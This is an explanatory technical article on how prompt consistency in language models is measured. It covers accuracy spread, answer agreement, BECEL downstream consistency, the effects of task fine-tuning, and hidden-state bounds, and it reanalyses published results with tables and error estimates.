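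The threshold is rather lenient. It is the standard deviation of LLaMA's agreement across its three ParaRel prompts, and three prompts are too few to estimate an average precisely. If they were a random sample of the prompts one might use, a conventional 95% interval for the difference between LLaMA and a tuned model would extend about 3 points or more in each direction, and the largest gain is only 2.9 points. The results still lean towards tuning, since eight of the ten tuned models score higher than LLaMA. But all ten are compared with the same LLaMA score, so an unlucky choice of prompts for LLaMA would have made all of them look better.

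That possibility matters because the base and tuned models had different ParaRel prompts. The tuned models' agreement varied less from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.8 points, but their three prompts may have been more alike than LLaMA's.

Greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the ParaRel gains, because accuracy barely changed. Unnatural Instructions has 2.9 points more agreement than LLaMA but only 0.4 points more accuracy.

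The other two model families give opposite results:

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU spread | ParaRel accuracy | ParaRel agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL (base model) | 24.9 | 2.1 | 48.1 | 75.5 |
| FlanT5-XL | 48.5 | 0.3 | 55.0 | 80.1 |
| Falcon-7B (base model) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 63.5 | 76.2 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 25.7 | 3.8 | 55.0 | 72.2 |

FlanT5-XL improved on both measures. Falcon-7B-Instruct had the same spread as its base model, but its agreement on ParaRel was 4 points lower. Fierro and colleagues suggest that their prompts may not have suited it, and its ParaRel accuracy also fell by 8.5 points, which fits that explanation. But unsuitable prompts could make a base model look less consistent too.

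### Is a lower spread the same as greater consistency?

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25% under every instruction, and its spread would be close to zero. LLaMA's accuracy of 31.1% is not far above 25%, but its spread is larger than that of any tuned version, so it was not simply guessing. Perhaps it could only partly handle the multiple-choice layout, and some instructions helped it more than others.

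If so, tuning may have reduced the spread by teaching the models to answer multiple-choice questions. The results fit this account. Open Assistant 1 gained the least accuracy of the ten tuned LLaMA versions and has the largest spread. FlanT5-XL gained 23.6 points of accuracy and its spread nearly disappeared, while Falcon-7B-Instruct gained 0.6 points and its spread did not change. Across LLaMA and its ten tuned versions, the correlation between accuracy and spread is −0.88, although it weakens to −0.38 without LLaMA and Open Assistant 1. Comparing base and tuned models with similar accuracy would help separate gains in consistency from gains in skill at the test.

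Spread also misses answers that change without altering the total number right.

### How much of the spread is chance?

The MMLU questions are a sample of the questions one could ask, so accuracy on them has a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for an accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent questions:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For LLaMA, $a$ is 0.311 and $n$ is about 14,000, which gives 0.4 points. Asking each question nine times, with three instructions and three option orders, doesn't provide nine times as many independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

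The margin of error for a difference in accuracy between two instructions can be smaller, because the model answers the same questions under both. A hard question lowers both accuracies without changing the difference between them. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question before averaging across questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this method, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can detect differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

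For two instructions that give about the same accuracy, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of questions that the model gets right under one instruction and wrong under the other, and $n$ is the number of questions. If $d$ is 10%, the standard error is 0.27 points. Three instructions with equal long-run accuracy would still show an average spread of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest results, from noise alone. Averaging over option orders would reduce this spread somewhat.

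Four of the tuned models have spreads of 0.3 or less, which chance alone could produce. Fierro and colleagues do not report $d$, but the difference between SuperNI's 0.2 and Baize's 0.5 probably means little. LLaMA's spread of 1.6 points is harder to attribute to chance. Even if its answers under different instructions were as unrelated as those of two separate models, $d$ would be about 43% and chance would produce an average spread of about 0.7 points. The fall from LLaMA to most of its tuned versions is therefore probably real, at least for these three instructions.

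### More wordings, larger spread

Adding a wording can widen the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy but cannot narrow it, so spread tends to grow with the number of wordings. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected spread is 1.7 standard deviations with 3 wordings, 3.1 with 10, and 5.0 with 100. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread in about 17% of tasks. Top-1 agreement doesn't have this problem because it is an average over pairs, so adding wordings only makes it more precise.

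Fierro and colleagues used three wordings for every model, so their comparison between models is fair as far as the number of wordings is concerned. But their spreads of 0.2 to 1.6 points are not comparable with the median spread of 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues found with ten formats.

Averaging over many subjects also makes the spread smaller, because an instruction that helps in one subject may hurt in another. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. The spreads were fairly small over the whole test, but within a single subject they averaged around 10 points for most models. Some of that is chance, since a subject has only about 250 questions on average. If switching between any two templates changed whether the answer was right on 10% of questions, chance alone would give a spread of about 7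 points over 100 templates.

### The case for testing with many prompts

In early 2024, large benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-bench still had a single instruction for each task. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued that results from a single instruction were unreliable, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. For 25 tasks, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo write paraphrases of the instruction, more than 200 per task on average, and removed the incorrect ones by hand. For the other 14, they used paraphrases written by people.

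The wording of the instruction often changed which model looked best. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one instruction and ninth under another. Changing one word could have a large effect. When an instruction to write a word that "excludes" a given letter was changed to say "lacks", Flan-T5-XL gained 46 points on average and the smaller Flan-T5-large lost 28. Some of these tasks have as few as 26 test items, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, but the largest changes are well beyond that.

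All 16 models in the main experiment were instruction-tuned, and they were still sensitive to wording. Without untuned models for comparison, the study cannot show whether tuning helps. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the variation in such studies comes from rigid scoring. Mizrahi and colleagues did use exact matching, a rigid method, for the BIG-bench tasks.

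Mizrahi and colleagues proposed choosing a summary to suit the purpose:

- The maximum accuracy over all wordings suits a developer who will pick one good prompt and keep it. They advise checking that prompt on new questions, because the winner may owe part of its score to luck.
- The average accuracy suits the developer of a general model, whose users will phrase their requests in many ways.
- A combined score suits products that need both. It is the maximum multiplied by 1 minus the difference between the maximum and the average.

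On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct scored 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17% across instructions, a gap of 0.57. Its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32. A model that scored 74% under every instruction would get 0.74.

The main objection to testing with many prompts is cost, since 100 prompts require 100 times as many answers. Polo and colleagues reduce this by asking each question under only a few of the templates and estimating the rest. In the simplest version of their method, each template $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the probability of a right answer is

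$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

They fit these values to the answers they have, then predict the missing answers. With more detailed information about the templates, they could estimate the distribution of accuracy over 100 templates on MMLU using about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. They report percentiles of this distribution, such as the 5th, which indicates the accuracy someone with little skill at writing prompts might get. Unlike spread, a percentile doesn't systematically grow with the number of templates.

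Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, say that most model testing still relies on accuracy on a single prompt. They measured spread across four prompts for ten instruction-tuned models with one to eight billion parameters. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, the spread was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini (95% interval 5.0 to 12.0) and 50.0 points for Mistral-7B (44.8 to 54.6). One of the four prompts added three worked examples, so not all of this variation comes from wording.

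Studies that look for the best and worst prompts also need enough questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) tested how often the same prompt ranks first when the evaluation conditions change, including the sample of questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prompt that ranked first most often did so only about 40% of the time with 50 questions, and usually no more than 60% with 200. When the top prompt depends this much on the sample, the gap between best and worst is partly luck. Researchers can remove that part by choosing the best and worst prompts on half of the questions and measuring the gap on the other half.

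## How is it measured after fine-tuning for a task?

Developers often fine-tune a model for one task by training it further on examples of that task. Downstream consistency is the agreement between a fine-tuned model's predictions on original test items and its predictions on altered versions of them. To measure it, Fierro and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and its ten instruction-tuned versions on four tasks, then tested them on the BECEL benchmark.

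### The tasks and the altered items

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, created 19 test sets from seven existing datasets. Fierro and colleagues used four of the datasets:

- SNLI gives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.
- RTE also gives a premise and a hypothesis, but asks only whether the premise entails the hypothesis.
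- MRPC, the news sentences from the vector comparison, asks whether two sentences mean the same.
- WiC gives two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both.

The benchmark alters items in several ways, three of which Fierro and colleagues used. Here they are on a made-up item like those in MRPC:

| Form | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
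| Original | The mayor resigned on Friday. | On Friday the mayor stepped down. | Same meaning |
| Paraphrased | The mayor resigned on Friday. | The mayor quit on Friday. | Same meaning |
| Swapped | On Friday the mayor stepped down. | The mayor resigned on Friday. | Same meaning |
| Negated | The mayor resigned on Friday. | On Friday the mayor did not step down. | Different meaning |

Jang and colleagues produced the paraphrases with QuillBot, a rewriting tool. Three people rated each paraphrase's similarity to the original from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that averaged at least 4. To make the negated items, the researchers inserted a word such as "not" or replaced an adjective or adverb with its opposite. They kept the items that averaged 2 or less, then checked them by hand.

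Swapping the sentences works for every item in MRPC and WiC, but for only some items in SNLI and RTE. "A man in a red coat is running" entails "A man is running", but not the reverse. The swapped SNLI items therefore include only contradictions, and the swapped RTE items include only pairs without entailment. Negation, by contrast, reliably changes the answer only if the original sentences mean the same or the first entails the second.

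The test sets differ greatly in size:

| Form | SNLI | RTE | MRPC | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 4,406 | 248 | 202 | 140 |
| Swapped | 3,237 | 1,241 | 3,668 | 5,428 |
| Negated | 2,204 | 153 | 290 | None |

### Why test negation?

Although negation changes the meaning, the negated items help identify models that never change their answer. A model that always replied "same meaning" would score 100% on paraphrased and swapped items, but 0% on negated ones.

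T5-XL comes fairly close to this on RTE. After fine-tuning, it gave the same answer to 94.0% of paraphrased items, more than LLaMA or any of its tuned versions. But it was right only 57.8% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and it changed its answer on only 19.0% of negated items. Its high consistency probably comes from giving the same answer to most questions.

A model can score well on negation without understanding it. Almost 68% of the SNLI training items with a negation in the hypothesis have the label "contradiction", so a model can learn to choose that label whenever the hypothesis contains "not". Jang and colleagues think this is the main reason models do so much better on negated SNLI items than on the other tasks. LLaMA shows the same pattern, with 83.4% on SNLI and 32.1% on MRPC.

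### The formula and a misprint

Let $M(e_i)$ be the model's prediction on original item $i$ and $M(e_i')$ its prediction on the altered version. For $N$ paraphrased or swapped items,

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[M(e_i)=M(e_i')\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A model that gives matching answers on 170 of 200 paraphrased items scores 85%. For negated items, the formula counts answers that differ.

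Fierro and colleagues define consistency as 1 − $\tau$, where $\tau$ is supposed to measure inconsistency. But their printed formula for $\tau$ counts agreement on paraphrased and swapped items. It omits the "1 −" at the start of the original formula in *BECEL*.

The results do not seem to have this error. Read literally, LLaMA's 84.3% on paraphrased SNLI items would mean that its answers agreed on only 15.7% of them. But its accuracy on SNLI is 87.0%, and if it is about as accurate on the paraphrases, its answers must agree on at least about 74% of the items.

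### Results for LLaMA and its tuned versions

The table shows percentages averaged over the tasks and is sorted by consistency on paraphrased items. The accuracy, paraphrase and first negation columns give the averages that Fierro and colleagues report. The other two columns are averages of the results for individual tasks in their appendix.

| Model | Accuracy | Paraphrased | Negated | Negated, without WiC | Swapped |
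|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 78.4 | 89.4 | 51.0 | 64.8 | 81.1 |
| Baize | 75.0 | 87.5 | 46.5 | 59.1 | 79.0 |
| Alpaca | 76.1 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 59.8 | 80.2 |
| SuperNI | 75.1 | 86.9 | 45.1 | 57.8 | 80.5 |
| Dolly | 75.4 | 86.2 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 80.1 |
| CoT | 76.6 | 86.1 | 51.9 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 75.2 | 85.6 | 46.2 | 58.6 | 77.0 |
| ShareGPT | 74.8 | 85.6 | 42.8 | 54.1 | 79.4 |
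| Unnatural Instructions | 76.8 | 85.2 | 50.0 | 62.6 | 81.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 75.8 | 84.8 | 47.6 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| **LLaMA-7B (base model)** | **74.4** | **84.7** | **42.3** | **54.2** | **80.7** |

On paraphrased items, LLaMA scores 84.7% and the tuned models score 84.8% to 89.4%. On negated items, LLaMA scores 42.3% and the tuned models score 42.8% to 51.9%. LLaMA scores lowest on both, so the paper concludes that instruction tuning improves downstream consistency.

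Most of the paraphrase gains are small for tests of this size. RTE, MRPC and WiC have only 140 to 248 paraphrased items each, but each counts as much in the average as SNLI. The choice of test items alone gives the difference between two models' averages a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, or somewhat less because both models answer the same items. Flan V2's gain of 4.7 points is clearly larger than that, but GPT4-Alpaca's gain of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance.

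The gains also depend on the task. On average, the tuned models are 5.6 points more consistent than LLaMA on MRPC, 2.9 on RTE and 1.0 on SNLI, but 2.3 points less consistent on WiC, where nine of the ten score below LLaMA.

Flan V2 has the highest accuracy and the highest paraphrase consistency. Its instruction data comes from existing language-processing datasets, so it may have been trained on these or similar tasks before the task-specific fine-tuning.

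### Lower consistency when the sentences are swapped

The paper's main results table leaves out the swapped items, on which the ten tuned models average 80.1%, slightly below LLaMA's 80.7%. Seven of the ten score lower than LLaMA, two of them by only 0.2 points and Open Assistant 1 by 3.7 points.

Most of the decline is on MRPC, where eight tuned models score below LLaMA, and on WiC, where nine do. These two datasets also have the most swapped items, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain most of the differences. Variation between training runs might explain them, since Fierro and colleagues report only one result per model and task, whereas Jang and colleagues averaged five runs.

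The test behind this decline may partly measure memorisation. Jang and colleagues took the swapped items for RTE, MRPC and WiC from those datasets' training sets, which gave them many more items. If Fierro and colleagues fine-tuned on the usual training sets, their models had already seen the original pairs with the right answers. A model that memorised those answers could get the original right and still misjudge the swapped version.

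A model's swap score can also fall because the model has improved. A model that gives the same answer to most items is consistent when the sentences are swapped, and it may lose some of that consistency as it learns to tell the items apart. FlanT5-XL scores 4 points lower than T5-XL on swapped items in both MRPC and WiC, although it is about 10 points more accurate on each. This may also explain some of the decline in the LLaMA family, because LLaMA kept its answer on more than two thirds of the negated MRPC items.

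Even so, the swap results do not support the claim that instruction tuning improves consistency. There is also much room for improvement, since swapping the sentences changed LLaMA's answer on 12.3% of the MRPC pairs. When Jang and colleagues gave five people 30 MRPC questions each, the swap changed only 0.7% of their answers.

### Problems with the negation scores

Fierro and colleagues included WiC in their negation average, although negation doesn't change the right answer for that task. For example, "carry" has the same meaning in "Sound carries well over water" and "Sound does not carry well over water". Jang and colleagues call negation invalid for WiC and report no results for it, but their data repository lists a WiC negation set. *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2023), whose set-up Fierro and colleagues followed, also left out negation for WiC.

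LLaMA's negation score on WiC is 6.9%, so it kept its answer on 93.1% of the items. That is the right behaviour, but it counts as failure in the average. Without WiC, LLaMA's average rises from 42.3% to 54.2%, and the tuned models' averages range from 54.1% to 65.4%. Nine of the ten tuned models still score higher than LLaMA, and ShareGPT scores about the same.

The score also counts some correct answers as failures. If a model wrongly decides that the two original sentences about the mayor have different meanings, and then rightly decides the same about the negated pair, its two answers match and the item counts as a failure. Jang and Lukasiewicz therefore added a version of the measure that includes only items where the model judges the original pair correctly. On MRPC, this reduced ChatGPT's failure rate from 26.0% to 7.0%.

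Fierro and colleagues did not make this adjustment, so some of the gain on negated items may come from greater accuracy. All ten tuned models are more accurate than LLaMA on average. Across the 11 models, accuracy correlates with the negation score at 0.87, whether or not WiC is included. Accuracy correlates less strongly with paraphrase consistency, at 0.57.

### Separating consistency from accuracy

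Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, offer a way to separate the two. Their measure, $P_C$, is the probability that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If $\theta$ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then, averaging over problems,

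$$P_C=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]+\mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^2]$$

Suppose a model is 80% accurate. If it gets every wording right on 80% of the problems and every wording wrong on the rest, $P_C$ is 1. If it instead gets 80% of the wordings right on every problem, $P_C$ is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, the lowest value possible at that accuracy when the paraphrases are chosen at random.

From $P_C$ and the accuracy $A$, Srikanth and colleagues calculate how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from wording:

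$$\text{share due to wording}=\frac{(1-P_C)/2}{A(1-A)}$$

The share is 0% in the first example and 100% in the second.

MRPC and RTE have only two possible answers, so a model is consistent on a paraphrased item when it gets both versions right or both wrong. On MRPC, the formula gives a share of about 57% for LLaMA and 33% for Flan V2. Nine of the ten tuned models have a lower share than LLaMA on MRPC, and eight do on RTE. These estimates are rough because the accuracy figures may not come from exactly the items that Jang and colleagues paraphrased. Still, they suggest that greater accuracy does not fully explain the gains in paraphrase consistency on these two tasks.

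### Corrected scores for T5 and Falcon

One table in the paper gives negation scores above 99% for the other two model families, but the results for individual tasks contradict this. T5-XL, for example, scores 80.4% on SNLI, 19.0% on RTE, 5.9% on MRPC and 5.6% on WiC, an average of 27.7%.

| Model | Negated, as printed | Negated, recalculated | Negated, without WiC | Paraphrased | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
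| T5-XL (base model) | 99.7 | 27.7 | 35.1 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
| FlanT5-XL | 99.3 | 65.6 | 83.0 | 91.1 | 88.7 |
| Falcon-7B (base model) | 99.6 | 35.3 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 81.2 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 99.6 | 40.5 | 50.3 | 85.8 | 82.0 |

The likely cause is a mix-up of units. T5-XL's average is 0.277 as a fraction, and subtracting that from 100 gives 99.7. The same calculation reproduces the other three printed scores.

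Fierro and colleagues concluded from the printed scores that both model families handle negation well and that instruction tuning doesn't change this. The recalculated scores are much lower, but they support the paper's main claim better. On negation, FlanT5-XL scores 38 points higher than T5-XL, and Falcon-7B-Instruct scores 5 points higher than Falcon-7B. Both tuned models also score higher on paraphrased and swapped items, although FlanT5-XL's lead on swapped items is only 0.2 points.

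### What does task training do to consistency?

Fierro and colleagues tested every model after fine-tuning, so their results cannot show how much the fine-tuning itself changed consistency. Electra-large, an older model that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned, averaged about 92% on paraphrased items across the four tasks, while ChatGPT, which Jang and Lukasiewicz tested without task training, averaged about 86%. This comparison gives only a hint of fine-tuning's effect, because the two models differ in much more than task training.

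*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) compared the same models before and after training on a task. The main experiment used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All of them were already instruction-tuned, although the paper sometimes calls them "pretrained". The study therefore measures the effect of further training on instruction-tuned models and doesn't compare them with base models.

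The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a search dataset, using a single instruction. Each model then ranked 100 candidate passages for each test query, under ten new wordings of the instruction. GPT-5.5 drafted these wordings, and Choi checked and revised them by hand. Unlike BECEL, this test changes only the instruction and keeps the items the same.

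Choi scored the top ten passages in each ranking with nDCG@10, which is 100 for a perfect ranking if one writes it as a percentage. Prompt sensitivity is the standard deviation of this score across the ten wordings:

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(m_k-\bar{m})^2}$$

Here $m_k$ is the score under wording $k$ and $\bar{m}$ is the average. The table shows $S$ in points, with the average ranking score in brackets. Choi trained each model separately with a short instruction and with one that defined relevance in detail. The results after training are averages over three runs.

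| Qwen3 model | Before task training | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.05 (37.5) | 2.65 (52.4) | 2.99 (50.2) |
| 4 billion | 3.32 (63.8) | 1.43 (72.4) | 1.52 (71.0) |
| 8 billion | 1.26 (71.0) | 0.86 (74.1) | 1.89 (72.9) |

Task training reduced sensitivity to wording by 71% and 67% for the smallest model, and by 57% and 54% for the middle one. All four 95% intervals exclude zero. Before task training, the smallest model's ranking score ranged from 20.0 under one wording to 47.5 under another.

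Some of this may reflect greater skill at the task. The 4-billion-parameter model after training with the detailed instruction and the 8-billion-parameter model before training have the same average score, 71.0, and similar sensitivities, 1.52 and 1.26. LLaMA's spread on MMLU was hard to interpret for the same reason.

### The effect of the training instruction

For the 8-billion-parameter model, sensitivity fell by 31% with the short training instruction and rose by 50% with the detailed one. Neither change is reliable by itself, because both 95% intervals include zero (−1.51 to +0.32 points for the short instruction, −0.73 to +1.66 points for the detailed one).

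The difference between the two trained models is more certain. Sensitivity was 1.03 points higher after training with the detailed instruction than with the short one (interval 0.21 to 1.73), and it was higher in all three training runs. After training with a third instruction, intermediate in length and detail, sensitivity was 1.06 points higher than with the short one. In the two smaller models, sensitivity did not differ reliably between training instructions.

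The model trained with the detailed instruction did worst on a very short test wording that asks only whether the passage answers the query, scoring 69.0, slightly below its 70.2 before training. Its average over all ten wordings rose. The model may have come to depend on the longer definition of relevance. Choi does not draw this conclusion, because the training instructions differ in both length and detail, and three instructions are too few to tell which property matters.

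Choi repeated the experiment with two instruction-tuned models from other families:

| Model | Before task training | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.55 |

The difference for Gemma is in the same direction as for the largest Qwen3 model, but its interval includes zero. Mistral shows no such difference. The effect of the training instruction therefore doesn't depend on size alone.

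Other studies also disagree about whether fine-tuning for a task makes models more consistent. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes 12 models trained with a single prompt template to produce random samples from a stated distribution. After training, all 12 varied less across reworded and reformatted prompts, but their errors were also smaller overall, which left less room for variation. Srikanth and colleagues, however, report that consistency on two reasoning tasks rose sharply with pretraining but not with fine-tuning.

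### Free generation and forced choice

The scoring method can also affect the result. In another experiment, Choi trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Amazon data to judge whether a product matches a shopping query, then scored its answers in two ways. In free generation, the model writes "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", and a program reads the label from the text. In forced choice, a program picks whichever of the two labels the model gives the higher probability.

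| Scoring method | Before task training | After, first instruction | After, tenth instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Forced choice | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.38 |

The figures are standard deviations of accuracy across ten wordings, in percentage points. Sensitivity appears to rise after training under free generation, but not under forced choice. Average accuracy was nearly the same with both methods and rose from about 66% to 67%. Badly formatted answers do not explain the difference, since 99.8% of the freely generated answers contained a valid label.

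The differences are small, however, and Choi gives no margins of error. The accuracies before training are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests that the test set had about 600 items. If switching between two wordings changed whether the model was right on 10% of items, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

Unlike in the search experiment, the ten test wordings here include the two training instructions. Under free generation, each trained model scored highest on the instruction it was trained with, which adds to the measured sensitivity. Across the other eight wordings, the standard deviation of accuracy, calculated from averages over the three runs, was 1.3 points before training, 0.7 after training with the first instruction and 1.4 after training with the tenth. Much of the apparent rise in sensitivity under free generation therefore comes from the models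 doing especially well on wordings they had already seen.

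## Why is one definition not enough?

The cosine gap, top-1 agreement, spread and downstream consistency measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. Some of these conflicts follow from the definitions alone, and others appear in published results.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two wordings. It gets the first 50 right with wording A and the last 50 right with wording B.

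| | Questions 1–50 | Questions 51–100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| Wording B | Wrong | Right | 50% |

The spread is zero, the best possible score. But the model gets each question right under one wording and wrong under the other, so its two answers never match and top-1 agreement is 0%, the worst possible score.

The opposite conflict cannot occur. Two accuracies can differ only because of questions on which the answers differ, so for any two wordings

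$$\text{spread}\le 1-\text{agreement}$$

If the answers agree on 95% of questions, the spread is at most 5 points, so high agreement guarantees a low spread. But the answers can disagree on many questions even when the spread is low.

Faghih and colleagues use two figures that show this kind of instability. Best-case accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right under at least one wording, and all-wordings accuracy is the share it gets right under every wording. In the example these are 100% and 0%. Both depend on how many wordings there are. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right under each wording would get only 35% of questions right under all ten of ten wordings. Guessing also raises best-case accuracy on multiple-choice tests, because six random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 82% of the time.

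Researchers tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. They compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across the different wordings. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but the result changed on up to 23% of questions. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell only from 9.1% to 6.8%, while the result changed on 21.8% of questions.

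Some of those changes cannot affect accuracy. Each SimpleQA response is graded as right, wrong or not attempted. At most 15.9% of the questions (9.1% plus 6.8%) can have moved into or out of "right", so on at least 5.9% the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which a user would notice.

### Stable rankings with unstable answers

A benchmark can rank models reliably even when their answers change with the wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model's answer varied across wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation between the original and reworded tests, which is 1 when the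 order is identical, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

Mizrahi and colleagues found much less stable rankings. In 15 of 25 tasks, they found two instructions that put the models in mostly opposite orders.

Much of this difference comes from how the studies were designed. Lunardi and colleagues reworded each question separately, so gains and losses could cancel out over thousands of questions. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded an instruction shared by all the questions, which can help or hurt a model on every question at once. They also tested many instructions, each on a sample of 100 questions, and picked the pair whose results conflicted most. The models that Lunardi and colleagues tested also ranged in average accuracy from 24% to 87%, so their ranking was hard to change.

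### Consistent answers that are wrong

Elazar and colleagues used a baseline that always gives the most common answer, and it is perfectly consistent because it ignores the subject of the question. A classifier that always gave the same label would likewise have zero spread across wordings.

Real models sometimes seem to behave this way. The six weakest models that Lunardi and colleagues tested come from five different families, but their accuracies match to within a percentage point on every benchmark. For example, all six score about 22% on one set of science questions, 27% on another, and 25% on a test of common sense. Six models guessing at random would be unlikely to match so closely, so each one probably chose the same option number for every question.

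One of the six is the base model Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407, whose instruction-tuned version averages 63%. If the base model does always choose the same option, its agreement is 100%, and tuning can only lower it. Someone who measured only agreement would then conclude that tuning made the model less consistent, even though the base model was not really answering the questions.

Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (0.79). These six models may also help explain the negative correlation, because all six are in the smaller group and would combine very low accuracy with very high consistency.

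A model that responds to the question but always makes the same mistake is harder to detect. Suppose a model names each country's largest city instead of its capital, however the question is worded. This mistake shows up only in the model's accuracy. Its agreement is still 100% and its spread is zero, and its vectors may have a large cosine gap because it distinguishes a question about Australia from one about Canada.

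### Do closer vectors give steadier answers?

If prompts with similar hidden states reliably led to similar answers, the vector measure would be a useful guide to the other measures. Liu and Chu offer a mathematical argument for this link in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026).

They treat the part of the model after a chosen layer as a function that turns a hidden state $h$ into the log probability of a next token $y$. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. The gradient $\nabla \log p(y\mid h_0)$ is a vector that contains the slope of the log probability in each direction at $h_0$. If the function were a straight line with those slopes, the change would be

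$$\log p(y\mid h_1)-\log p(y\mid h_0)\approx \nabla \log p(y\mid h_0)\cdot\Delta h$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors can be no larger than the product of their lengths, so the size of the change is at most about

$$\lVert\nabla \log p(y\mid h_0)\rVert\;\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

Suppose the hidden states are 70 apart and the gradient has length 0.02, a value chosen only for illustration. The log probability can then change by up to 1.4. Since $e^{1.4}$ is about 4, an answer's probability could rise from 20% to about 80% or fall to about 5%. At a distance of 7, the limit would be 0.14, and the probability would stay between about 17% and 23%.

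The distance of 70 comes from Liu and Chu's experiments, which tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters and put each question into 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, on a set of science questions, the distance between prompts with the same meaning rose from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank with depth, but the product of gradient and distance tended to rise in every model and on every dataset. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move paraphrases apart instead of clustering them, which makes different answers possible.

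They then used activation steering, which changes the hidden states directly. For each pair of prompts, they replaced the first prompt's hidden state at one layer with the second prompt's and let the model finish its computation. They compared the resulting log probability with the one the second prompt normally gives. The table shows the average difference for Qwen1.5-4B on the science questions and the corresponding probability ratio.

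| Where they replaced the hidden state | Difference in log probability | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through the network | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference shrank in all 11 models on all four multiple-choice datasets, and it shrank more when the replacement came later. This confirms that the hidden state affects the answer, as expected, since the model computes its answer from hidden states. But the experiment copied the whole vector, so it cannot show whether the distance between the vectors matters or only the parts of them that affect the answer.

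### Why the bound is a weak guide

The steering results also show a flaw in the bound. After the replacement, the distance at that layer is 0, so the formula implies no difference in log probability, but differences of 0.73 to 1.66 remained. This is probably because the formula represents each prompt by a single vector, while the later layers also use the hidden states of the prompt's other tokens, which still differed.

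This matters for the claim about growing distances. Each pair of prompts has only one difference in final log probability, and a valid bound at any layer would limit that difference. If the formula held in the early layers, where the distance is nearly 0, it would guarantee nearly identical answers however far apart the vectors moved later. A bound that rises with depth therefore shows that the later bounds are looser, not that the answers are becoming less stable.

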